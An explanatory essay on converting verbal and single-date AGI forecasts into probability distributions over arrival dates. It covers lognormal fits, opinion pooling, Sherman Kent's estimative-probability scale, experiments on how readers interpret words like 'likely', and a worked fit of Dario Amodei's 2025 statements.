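# Turning verbal and point-date AGI claims into probability distributions

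## What a claim about the arrival of AGI leaves unsaid

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work. Company heads, researchers and professional forecasters often say when they expect it. Some use words ("within a few years"), while others name a year ("2028") or give a range ("two to three years"). People in the field call such a statement a timeline.

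AGI timelines are hard to compare or merge into one estimate because some are phrases and others are years, and because two people who both name 2030 may hold quite different beliefs. The usual remedy is to rewrite each claim as a probability distribution over dates. The claim specifies very little of that distribution, so whoever converts it has to supply the rest.

### The arrival distribution

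An arrival distribution is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined kind of AI first exists. It is easiest to picture as a rising curve whose height at each future date is the cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by then. A percentile is the date at which the curve reaches a given percentage, such as 10% or 90%. The 50th percentile is the median date, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

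The modal year is the most likely year, where the cumulative curve climbs fastest. Its probability may still be small if the forecaster spreads belief over several decades. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability. The mode, median and mean coincide in a symmetrical bell curve, but beliefs about AGI are seldom symmetrical, because a future arrival cannot come earlier than today but can come very late. A long right tail, the part of the distribution that covers late dates, moves the mean later but hardly affects the mode.

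*Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes a probability distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, drew for the arrival of AI that equals the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In early 2026, its mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. Its median was 2030, and its 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. These summaries are easy to confuse. Press reports have compared an old modal year from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, with a newer median, an error the group set out to correct in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

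### One belief, several timelines

The lognormal distribution has the lopsided shape that such beliefs tend to take. It is the curve that results when the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution. Two numbers fix it: the median wait $m$, in years, and the spread $\sigma$ (sigma), which sets how wide the distribution is around the median. The cumulative probability after $t$ years is

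$$F(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, which any spreadsheet will compute. The other summaries follow from the same two numbers:

$$\text{mode} = m\,e^{-\sigma^2} \qquad \text{mean} = m\,e^{\sigma^2/2} \qquad \text{percentile} = m\,e^{\sigma z}$$

Here $z$ is the standard normal value for the chosen percentage: about 1.28 for the 90th percentile and −1.28 for the 10th.

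With a median of 4 years and a spread of 1, the mode falls at about 1.5 years and the mean at about 6.6. Someone with this belief could honestly report any of the three as their timeline, but the cumulative probability is 16% at the mode and 69% at the mean.

Some probability may belong to no date at all. The probability of never is the share that a person places on the event not happening, ever. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, has long had a way to handle this, because some patients in a medical study never relapse. Statisticians call a cumulative curve improper if it levels off below 100%, a term that *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) defines. The standard model, which appears in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026), mixes a "never" group with an ordinary waiting-time curve.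 If $q$ is the probability of never and $F_0$ is the curve for the cases in which the event does happen, then

$$F(t) = (1 - q)\,F_0(t)$$

If the worked example includes a 10% probability that AGI never arrives, the overall curve reaches 50% when $F_0$ reaches 0.5/0.9, or about 55.6%, which moves the median from 4 years to about 4.6. The most likely arrival time does not change. The curve approaches 90% but never reaches it, so there is no 90th percentile. The mean is infinite or undefined because it has to include a 10% chance that there is no arrival date.

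Koby Lewis discussed which statistic a stated timeline refers to in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, an April 2026 note on the forum LessWrong. Lewis first took "I have a two-year timeline" to refer to the mean, then realized that the mean does not exist for anyone who allows some chance that AGI never arrives, whether because of an unrelated catastrophe or an indefinite ban on development. That leaves the median and the conditional mean, which averages only over the cases where AGI arrives. Lewis guesses that most people intend the median, because forecasting sites and surveys that state their measure commonly use it, but allows that a speaker may have no particular measure in mind. A commenter reported thinking in terms of the mode, which tends to make timelines sound shorter.

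A claim that AGI is "two years" away implies very different probabilities depending on whether the figure is a median, a mean or a mode. If the spread is kept at 1 and the probability of never is ignored, a median of two years means a 50% chance of AGI within two years. A mean of two years implies a median of 1.2 years and a 69% chance within two, while a mode of two years implies a median of 5.4 years and a chance of only 16%. Lewis suggests that people state which measure they are using and mention any chance of never that is too large to neglect, but few public claims include either.

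### Why pooling needs the whole curve

To pool claims is to combine them into one distribution. A standard method, the linear opinion pool, takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities; *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) gives the formula. For arrival dates, this means averaging the cumulative probabilities at each date:

$$F_{\text{pool}}(t) = w_1F_1(t) + w_2F_2(t) + \dots + w_nF_n(t)$$

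with weights that sum to 1. Suppose one speaker has a median of 4 years and another a median of 20, both with lognormal curves of spread 1. At ten years the first curve stands at 82% and the second at 24%, so with equal weights the pool stands at 53%. Had the first speaker said only "about four years", there would be no figure for year ten to put into the sum.

The alternative, quantile averaging, is to average the speakers' dates at each percentile. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes linear pooling as a vertical average of the curves and quantile averaging as a horizontal one. In the example, the median is 8.9 years with the linear pool and 12 with the quantile average. Quantile averaging also tends to give a more confident result, because a linear pool widens the distribution when the speakers disagree. The gap between the methods grows when a speaker gives some probability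 to AGI never arriving. If one of the two speakers gives "never" 10% and the other gives it nothing, the linear pool gives it 5%. The quantile average gives it 10%, because the average of a date and "no date" is no date. Both methods need complete curves.

### Four gaps in a claim

A claim usually fixes only one or two points on the probability curve. "Even odds by 2030" fixes one, while "a 10% chance by 2028 and even odds by 2035" fixes two. Many claims fix none, because they give a date with no probability. Anyone converting a claim into a distribution therefore has four gaps to fill: the event the speaker means, the probability, the date, and the shape of the rest of the curve. A reading is one explicit way of filling these gaps, such as treating a named year as a median.

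**Which event.** Some people hold that AGI is already here, so on their usage there is no waiting time left to forecast. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a February piece in Nature mentioned in Ord's essay for Forethought, counts current language models as AGI by the standard of what individual humans can do. That standard demands neither perfection nor mastery of every task, as Johnson explains in an account of the piece from Chen and Belkin's university. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, also declared that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists.

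A stricter definition of AGI can push the predicted date out by decades. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an article in Korean, compares three groups of forecasters. The AI Futures Project gives dates for AI that can take over the coding at an AI lab, while the other two give dates for AGI itself. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's annual review, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, requires AI that outperforms top-tenth experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost, and its median forecast is 2050. The 23-year gap between these two may reflect a disagreement about progress, a difference in what they are predicting, or both, and the dates alone don't show which. Forecasts can also depend on conditions. The forecasts for 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and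 colleagues, 2026) assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

A claim such as "AGI in four years" doesn't specify a probability. It may mean that arrival by then is as likely as not, nearly certain, or just likely enough to worry about. With a spread of 1, the median is 1.1 years if four years is the 90th percentile and 14.4 years if it is the 10th. Ord suspects that this ambiguity explains much of the apparent disagreement. People alarmed or excited by AI talk about the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much, even if they think it less likely than not. More conservative people talk about the later years they find more probable, so both groups could be describing the same distribution. Ord also thinks nearly everyone would take "4 years" to mean roughly three to five, but in the worked example the chance of arrival in that range is about 20%.

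A bare "2030" covers twelve months, and "by 2030" may mean by the start of that year or by its end. When AI Futures Project charted its members' past statements, it entered a bare "2030" as 2030.5, the middle of the year, but "end of 2029" as 2030.0. That convention is sensible, but it is still the converter's choice. The choice matters more for nearer dates, because half a year is an eighth of a four-year wait and a quarter of a two-year one. On the worked example's curve, the cumulative probability rises from 45% at three and a half years to 55% at four and a half, so choosing the end of a named year instead of its start changes the probability by about ten percentage points. Durations such as "two years" also need a starting date, normally the day the speaker gave the estimate, which is often earlier than the day a newspaper printed it.

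**How the rest of the curve runs.** Suppose the other three gaps are closed and the speaker really does mean a median of four years. The lognormal is only one candidate for the shape. Another is the constant-hazard model, in which the chance of arrival is the same in every year that remains. Engineers use it for the lifetimes of components, and NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the American standards institute's handbook, lists the formulas:

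$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \qquad \text{median} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The hazard $\lambda$ is the rate of arrival per year. A median of four years requires $\lambda \approx 0.173$, which means a 16% chance of AGI in each year that begins without it. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors*, a guide to one forecasting model, presents a yearly version of this idea, with each year a trial that either produces AGI or does not.

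Under the constant-hazard model, the median further wait is always four years, no matter how many years have passed without AGI. Under the lognormal with a spread of 1, the median further wait after ten years without AGI is about 5.3 years. The table compares four curves that all give a 50% chance of AGI within four years.

| Curve | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 10 years | Mode (years) | Mean (years) | 90th percentile (years) |
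|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, spread 0.5 | 0.3% | 97% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Lognormal, spread 1 | 8% | 82% | 1.5 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| Lognormal, spread 1.5 | 18% | 73% | 0.4 | 12.3 | 27.3 |
| Constant hazard | 16% | 82% | 0 | 5.8 | 13.3 |

A speaker who gives only the median provides no basis for choosing between the rows, even though the chance of AGI within a year differs about sixtyfold across them.

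*On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) notes that even when an expert gives a median and both quartiles, infinitely many distributions fit those judgements. Experts may also be able to state a probability only to within about five percentage points. In the paper's worked example, that imprecision alone would let the median lie anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 years.

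*A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes the common practice as choosing a family of curves and then finding the member that minimises the squared gaps between the stated and fitted cumulative probabilities. With two stated points and a two-parameter family, the curve usually fits exactly. A lognormal will pass through both points, but so will a gamma distribution, the right-skewed curve that researchers have fitted to survey answers about AI, so an exact fit is not evidence that the chosen family is right.

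Kokotajlo's curve shows how far off an inferred tail can be. Ord puts its median at four years, with a 10% chance that AGI arrives within one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25. Someone who knew only the median and the one-year figure, and assumed a lognormal distribution, would get a log standard deviation of 1.08 and a 90th percentile of 16 years, which is nine years too early.

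## Sherman Kent's "serious possibility": how people read probability words

The claim "AGI is likely by 2030" gives a date but no numerical probability. To use it as a point on a probability distribution over arrival dates, someone has to decide what number "likely" stands for. US intelligence officers ran into this problem in 1951, and psychologists have since asked thousands of people to translate probability words into percentages.

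### The Yugoslav estimate

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key sentence called an attack a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had worked over the text. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that a few days after publication the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65:35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow Board members, who had all agreed to the wording, the same question. Their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

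The disagreement among the authors seems to have troubled Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in its series, and he wondered whether the Board had spent five months approving sentences its members did not actually agree on.

Kent blamed the word "possible". Analysts have enough evidence to quote odds for some future events, but for others they can honestly say only that the event is neither certain nor impossible. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for those cases, with no adjective attached. Any of ten horses in a race may win, he wrote, even one with three legs, so a bettor learns nothing about the odds from hearing that a win is possible. Adding "serious" suggested odds without specifying them. Kent conceded that in ordinary speech "possible" can also mean less likely than "probable", with a chance somewhere under 40, 30 or 20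 percent.

"AGI is possible by 2030" converts differently under the two uses. In Kent's sense, it rules out only 0% and 100%. In the everyday sense, it puts the probability of AGI by 2030 well below half, which makes it a mildly sceptical forecast.

### Kent's scale and its successors

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each. They soon gave this up because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have recovered them from the words. Next, they started from the numbers and defined only five levels. The scheme never became official, partly because colleagues whom Kent called "poets" thought it gave language a bogus precision.

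Other organisations later adopted their own scales. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues) sets out those of US intelligence and the UK's Defence Intelligence. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) gives the scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses in its reports.

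| Level | Kent | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 93% ± 6 | 95–99% | over 90% | over 99% |
| Very likely | – | 80–95% | 75–85% | over 90% |
| Likely or probable | 75% ± 12 | 55–80% | 55–70% | over 66% |
| About even | 50% ± 10 | 45–55% | – | 33–66% |
| Unlikely or probably not | 30% ± 10 | 20–45% | 15–20% | under 33% |
| Very unlikely | – | 5–20% | – | under 10% |
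| Remote or almost certainly not | 7% ± 5 | 1–5% | under 10% | under 1% |

"Likely" starts at 55% on two of these scales and at 66% on another, and it ends anywhere from 70% to 100%. The British scale also has a "realistic possibility" at 25–50%. Ho and colleagues point out that the two allied intelligence services disagree on every phrase and that neither tested its scale before adopting it. Kent's chart has no word for 12–20% or 60–63%. In his note to readers, he explains "unlikely" as about a one-in-four chance, although the chart centres "probably not" at 30%.

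Kent's list of synonyms can be applied to statements by AI companies. He groups "we believe" and "we estimate" with "probable", so "we believe AGI will arrive by 2030" would mean about 75%. He groups "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps" with "possible", which carries no odds. He adds that "could" often describes a capability, so "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar may mean only that they have the means. "We could have AGI by 2028" can be read the same way. Phrases such as "we believe it likely" are harder to convert because they express probability twice. If both parts meant 75%, the product would be 56%. Kent counted only "likely" and treated "we believe" as modesty.

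### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por tested the IPCC's scale on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. Each volunteer read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's translation table at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

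When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reading was 86% for "very likely", 67% for "likely" and 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%, although the IPCC defines it as over 90%. The translation table helped little, raising the share of people's ranges that fell wholly inside the official range from 6% to 13.5% (excluding "more likely than not"). Printing the ranges in the sentences helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official limits from 53% to 41%.

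The pull towards the middle also appears outside Illinois. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, ran a similar study in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, counts almost 11,000 valid responses and reports that respondents in every sample read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

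In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested how people read the US intelligence scale. They gave 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from real intelligence reports. Participants saw the probability words alone, with a link to the official table, with a pop-up note, or with the official range in brackets. The researchers then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range shares 10 points with the official 5–20%. Together the two ranges cover 19 points, so the overlap is 53%.

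The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% with the linked table, 40% with the pop-up and 66% with ranges in brackets. Fewer than half of those offered the table or the pop-up used it. AGI claims in speeches and interviews rarely come with a bracketed range, so the words-alone condition most closely matches how people hear them.

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018, each with between 11 and 683 participants, and calculated an average for each of 35 expressions. The averages ran from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", although those words ought to mean 0% and 100%. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed from one another by more than chance would explain. "Perhaps" averaged 50%, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, which measures the uncertainty in the average. Individual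 readers vary far more, so anyone converting "perhaps" into a distribution with a spread of 3.6 points would be much too confident.

The largest open dataset comes from an online quiz by Adam Kucharski. Respondents gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases and, in ten pairs, chose the phrase that conveyed the higher probability (Kucharski, *CAPphrase*). Minton, who reanalysed the data, counts 5,174 respondents. They chose to take the quiz, so they are not a representative sample. Answers varied most for "realistic possibility". In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski notes that the phrase now has an official UK meaning of 40–50%.

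The table gives figures for the stronger words in AGI claims. It includes results from two groups of intelligence analysts whom Ho and colleagues questioned, and from *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), a University of Illinois online survey taken mainly by undergraduates.

| Word | Central value | Spread | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | median 67% | one reader's own range: about 30 points | Budescu and colleagues |
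| Likely | mean 73% | standard deviation 13 points | Wintle and colleagues |
| Likely | means 69% (Canada), 74% (UK) | standard deviations 25 and 20 | Ho and colleagues |
| Probably | means 70% (Canada), 79% (UK) | standard deviations 27 and 19 | Ho and colleagues |
| Almost certainly | means 84% (Canada), 89% (UK) | standard deviations 24 and 15 | Ho and colleagues |
| Almost certain | median 95% | middle half of answers: 90–98% | University of Illinois |

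"Likely" and "probably" are close enough to treat as synonyms, as Ho and colleagues also concluded from the Canadian answers. Britons polled by YouGov placed "likely" slightly lower, at an average of 6.65 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Weaker words are harder to convert into probabilities. "Possible" typically means about 50%, but for some physicians it spans 63 percentage points, according to Dhami and Mandel's review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*. Kucharski's respondents split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys the higher probability. Kent grouped both with "perhaps", which has the 50% average mentioned earlier.

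It is safer to record a claim like "AGI could arrive by 2030" as a probability above zero and leave it out of any pool that needs a number. Entering 50% would be a mistake because it would give the claim a median date of 2030, the same as an explicit forecast of even odds. Some people probably answer 50% because it is the nearest thing on the scale to "can't say", which is close to the meaning Kent wanted for "possible".

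### Why the numbers move

Some of the spread is disagreement between people. Vogel and colleagues mention a study in which readings of "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop where the forecasting company Good Judgment asked trainees to put a number on a "fair chance", the phrase the US Joint Chiefs of Staff used in 1961 to describe the prospects of a CIA plan to topple Castro. The trainees' answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. People disagree more about negative words than positive ones. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviation was 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely".

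Individuals are also somewhat inconsistent with themselves. Budescu, Broomell and Por found that a person's number for a given word stayed fairly stable from sentence to sentence, but that people were less consistent in how they ordered the words. On average, volunteers who saw no numbers put words in the wrong order 1.8 times each, for instance by rating "likely" above "very likely". Kucharski showed every respondent one pair twice, with the order reversed, and some chose differently the second time.

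Context also affects how people read probability words. The Illinois volunteers gave "likely" a higher value in a sentence about extremely hot nights than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Dhami and Mandel report that when the subject is failure rather than success, people give low-probability words higher numbers and high-probability words lower ones. Ho and colleagues cite work showing that ideology and political affiliation influenced how people understood climate statements, although Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates in their intelligence sentences.

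Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox documented in 1986 that people also give a word like "likely" a higher number when the event has a high base rate, meaning that such events are common. AGI has no base rate, so readers may fall back on their own expectations. Someone who thinks AGI is near could then read "likely by 2030" as a higher probability than a sceptic would. If a converter translates fifty claims this way, their own opinion affects all fifty numbers in the pool.

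The answers are also coarse. More than half of the percentages in Kucharski's data were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. One respondent in five rounded every answer. So the difference between 73% and 75% for "likely" is smaller than the steps most people think in.

Readers' numbers are sometimes above the official scale and sometimes below it, so no single correction would fit every word and scale. Relative to the US scale, people understate "almost certainly" and overstate "likely". The average for "likely" in the study by Wintle and colleagues was 73%, above the official range's midpoint of 67.5%. The researchers also note that an earlier climate survey by Budescu's group found an average of 54% for "likely", which the IPCC defines as over 66%. They suggest that the subject matter or the layout of the two scales may explain the difference. The US scale gives "likely" a lower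 and an upper limit, while the IPCC's "over 66%" leaves readers to guess whether the word still applies at 95%.

### From a word to a distribution

A speaker who says "AGI is likely within four years" assigns some cumulative probability $p$ to AGI arriving by year four. There are three common ways to estimate a probability distribution over $p$.

In a **table look-up**, the converter takes the range for "likely" from an official scale and spreads belief evenly across it. On the US scale this gives a $p$ between 55% and 80%, with a mean of 67.5%. The method is quick and easy to check, but it relies on the speaker following the scale, which few people outside government have any reason to do. The sharp cutoffs are also artificial, since 79% counts as fully acceptable while 81% is ruled out.

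**The distribution of readers' answers.** Here the converter collects many people's best estimates for the word, removes obvious misreadings and uses the histogram as the distribution. Kucharski's rule is to drop any answer more than four standard deviations from the phrase's mean, which catches people who mistook "highly unlikely" for "highly likely". Because of rounding, the histogram has spikes at the tens and fives, so it helps to fit a smooth curve. A natural choice is the beta distribution, a flexible curve confined between 0 and 1. If the answers have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, its two parameters are

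$$\alpha = \mu k \qquad \beta = (1-\mu)k \qquad k = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{s^2} - 1$$

With the mean of 0.73 and standard deviation of 0.13 from Wintle and colleagues, $\alpha$ is about 7.8 and $\beta$ is about 2.9. The curve's 10th percentile is 55% and its 90th is 89%, with a 5% to 6% chance that the speaker's number is below 50%. The curve may still be too narrow, because the standard deviation covers all four groups in the experiment, including people who saw the official range in brackets.

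**The membership function.** A single best estimate ignores the fact that a word fits many numbers to different degrees. A membership function records the fit, from 0 (the number does not suit the word at all) to 1 (it suits it perfectly). Ho and colleagues had analysts rate 11 probabilities from 0% to 100% for each word. Wintle and colleagues used a shortcut that needs only a person's lowest value $L$, best value $B$ and highest value $H$, joined by straight lines:

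$$m(p) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p-L}{B-L} & L \le p \le B \\[2ex] \dfrac{H-p}{H-B} & B < p \le H \end{cases}$$

and zero elsewhere. Suppose one reader gives 55%, 75% and 90% for "likely", and another gives 40%, 60% and 80%. At 65%, the first reader's membership is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75, for an average of 0.625. At 50% the average is 0.25, and at 85% it is 0.17. Repeating this for every value of $p$ gives the group's curve.

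That curve measures how well each number fits the word. To turn it into a probability distribution, the converter multiplies it by a prior, which describes how plausible each value of the speaker's number was before anyone heard the word, and rescales the result to total 1. Rescaling without a prior means assuming that every number was equally plausible beforehand. For the two readers above, that assumption gives a mean of 66%.

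Competing words matter too, since a speaker who believed 95% would probably have said "very likely". Both teams therefore compared the curves of neighbouring words and assigned each word the range in which its own curve was highest. In Ho and colleagues' American climate sample, "likely" was assigned 40–75%. The range is this low because participants had only four words, none of which meant "about even", so "likely" had to cover part of the middle. The method still works better than the official scales. Ranges that Ho and colleagues drew from the Canadian analysts' curves captured the British analysts' readings 79% of the time on average, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the UK's own scale.

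The next table shows how much the choice affects the median wait for AGI, calculated by putting each central value into the lognormal curve with a spread of 1.

| Source of the number for "likely" | Range for $p$ | Central value | Median wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership ranges, US climate sample | 40–75% | 57.5% | 3.3 |
| UK Defence Intelligence scale | 55–70% | 62.5% | 2.9 |
| US intelligence scale | 55–80% | 67.5% | 2.5 |
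| Readers' answers, beta curve | 55–89% (10th–90th percentile) | 73% | 2.2 |
| Kent's scale | 63–87% | 75% | 2.0 |
| IPCC scale | 66–100% | 83% | 1.5 |

The same sentence implies a median of anywhere from 1.5 to 3.3 years, depending only on where the converter looked up one word.

In a linear pool, only the mean of the distribution over $p$ affects the pooled probability at year four. The rest of the distribution still shows how far that probability could move if the speaker meant something else. It also helps to convert each claim to numbers before combining any of them. Dhami and Mandel describe experiments in which people tended to average two numerical forecasts, but with two verbal forecasts they tended to treat a second "likely" as extra support and give a more extreme estimate.

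### Whether speakers mean what listeners hear

Nearly all of these figures come from people interpreting someone else's words. Someone converting a claim into a probability distribution needs to know what the speaker believed, and the Yugoslav case shows that this can differ widely from what readers infer.

Analysts and lay readers give "likely" similar values on average. The analysts questioned by Ho and colleagues, whose profession writes such assessments, averaged 69% and 74%, while the mostly lay readers in the study by Wintle and colleagues averaged 73%. Wintle and colleagues also cite research by Mandel, who found quite good agreement between what participants understood and what a Canadian intelligence unit intended. But for "almost certainly", the analysts' averages of 84% and 89% are well below the 95–99% on the US scale, so a reader who trusted that scale would think the analysts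 were more confident than they were.

These comparisons concern what a word means in general, but a forecaster may choose a word for reasons other than accuracy. In their review, Dhami and Mandel describe an experiment in which participants had to tell a friend that his stocks had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to call it "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform him more often said "evenly probable". A survey of how listeners interpret "a small probability" would not recover the 50% behind it. The review also reports that IPCC authors admit to choosing probability terms with policymakers' needs in mind, and that patients hear more risk in a term than clinicians do.

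A company head talking about AGI has investors, regulators and recruits to think of, and nobody has measured how those audiences affect the choice between "could" and "likely". The objection is therefore serious for AGI claims, and more serious for hedged words than for "likely". The best remedy is to ask the speaker, as the State Department's chairman did. If that isn't possible, a number the speaker has given elsewhere for the same event is better evidence than any survey.

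If neither is available, the converter can keep the listeners' average and widen the spread. Raising the standard deviation for "likely" from 13 points to 20, roughly the figure for the British analysts, widens the 10th-to-90th-percentile range from 55–89% to about 44–96%. The chance that the speaker thought the probability of AGI within the four years was below 50% rises from about 5% to 15%.

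## Dario Amodei's "possibly by 2026 or 2027": words attached to dates

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, twice put dates on very capable AI in early 2025. In January, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In February, a statement published by Anthropic on the AI Action Summit in Paris predicted AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

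Neither sentence contains a percentage. The January sentence places the arrival within a two-year window, while the February sentence is easier to convert to a probability distribution because it attaches a chance to each of two deadlines.

### Fitting a curve to the February sentence

Whether such AI exists by a given deadline is a yes-or-no question, so "possibly" and "almost certainly" each stand for a cumulative probability. Choosing a probability for each phrase gives two points on the arrival curve, which are enough to fix a lognormal's median wait $m$ and spread $\sigma$.

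The dates need a decision first. "By 2026 or 2027" names two deadlines, and the working below uses the later one, the end of 2027. It reads "no later than 2030" as the end of 2030. Counting from mid-February 2025, the waits are $t_1 = 2.88$ and $t_2 = 5.88$ years. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the standard normal values for the two probabilities, the curve passes through both points when

$$\ln t_1 = \ln m + \sigma z_1 \qquad \ln t_2 = \ln m + \sigma z_2$$

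Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the spread, and putting that back into the first gives the median:

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(t_2/t_1)}{z_2 - z_1} \qquad m = t_1 e^{-\sigma z_1}$$

Take "almost certainly" as 95%, the bottom of the US intelligence range, so that $z_2 = 1.645$. "Possibly" has no agreed value, so it is worth trying several. At 20%, $z_1 = -0.842$ and

$$\sigma = \frac{0.714}{1.645 + 0.842} = 0.287 \qquad m = 2.88 \times e^{0.287 \times 0.842} = 3.67$$

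A wait of 3.67 years puts the median in October 2028. At 60%, $z_1 = 0.253$ and

$$\sigma = \frac{0.714}{1.645 - 0.253} = 0.513 \qquad m = 2.88 \times e^{-0.513 \times 0.253} = 2.53$$

which puts the median in August 2027, 14 months earlier. The last column of the table repeats the fit with "almost certainly" at 84%, the average that Canadian intelligence analysts gave it.

| "Possibly" | Spread | Median | Peak of the curve | Chance by end of 2026 | Median if "almost certainly" is 84% |
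|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.29 | October 2028 | July 2028 | 1% | February 2029 |
| 40% | 0.38 | April 2028 | November 2027 | 8% | June 2028 |
| 50% | 0.43 | end of 2027 | July 2027 | 16% | end of 2027 |
| 60% | 0.51 | August 2027 | January 2027 | 28% | May 2027 |

Reading "possibly" as 20%, the lowest value, produces the narrowest curve because the curve then has to climb from 20% to 95% in three years. It puts 38% of the probability in 2028 and 26% in 2029, two years that Amodei did not mention in either statement. That is some reason to doubt the 20% reading.

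Lowering "almost certainly" to 84% moves the median by four months at most, but it stretches the right tail considerably. In the 60% row, the date by which arrival is 95% likely moves from the end of 2030 to early 2036. The probability assigned to "almost certainly" therefore matters mainly to people planning for late arrival.

The choice of deadline matters about as much as the choice of number for "possibly". If the word applies to the end of 2026 and means 40%, the median falls in April 2027, a year earlier than in the table. On every curve in the table, though, 2026 itself was unlikely. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, says most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. Someone who heard "2026" in Amodei's sentence could start complaining when the probability on the curve had reached only 8%.

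A converter who follows Kent and assigns no odds to "possibly" has only the 2030 point to work with. A 95% chance by the end of 2030 implies a median of April 2026 if the spread is 1, and the start of 2029 if it is 0.25. Nearly all the information about the median therefore comes from the converter's assumptions.

### What "most likely" describes

The January claim gives a range of dates, and the usual translations of "likely" into a probability do not apply to ranges. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, note that studies which put "likely" at around 70% have nearly always asked about events that either happen or don't. An arrival date, like the cost of a road, is a quantity with many possible values. In six studies with 2,228 participants, Teigen and colleagues tested what people mean by "likely" when it describes such a quantity.

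In the first three studies, participants saw a probability distribution for the cost of a Norwegian road project. They then completed a sentence on behalf of the project's experts, with one group giving a range for the "likely" costs and the other a range for the "most likely" costs. Formally, a likely range should cover at least 60% of the distribution, while the most likely range could be a narrow band around the peak. In the first study, both groups chose ranges about £45 million wide. The researchers then replaced the smooth curve with bars, and later printed a percentage above each bar, but the two groups still did not differ significantly. The ranges differed clearly only when the same people completed both sentences, and even then a fifth of them made the "most likely" range the wider one.

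Participants also stated the probability they expected the experts to give the range. In the third study, 43 people picked only the narrow middle of the graph as the "likely" costs. The probability printed on the graph for that range was about 16%. Ten people gave a number close to that, and most of the 43 answered above 50%.

The remaining studies gave people predefined segments to judge. One central segment, costs of £100–110 million, had a 15% probability, and 87.5% of participants called it likely. The two tails had probabilities of 17% and 18%, but only about a quarter of participants called either of them likely. Teigen and colleagues asked a separate group for numerical probabilities, and that group gave the central segment an average of 55%. For forecasts of sea level and COVID-19 infections, people also agreed more readily that a central segment with a 15% probability was "likely"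 than that a tail with a 42% probability was.

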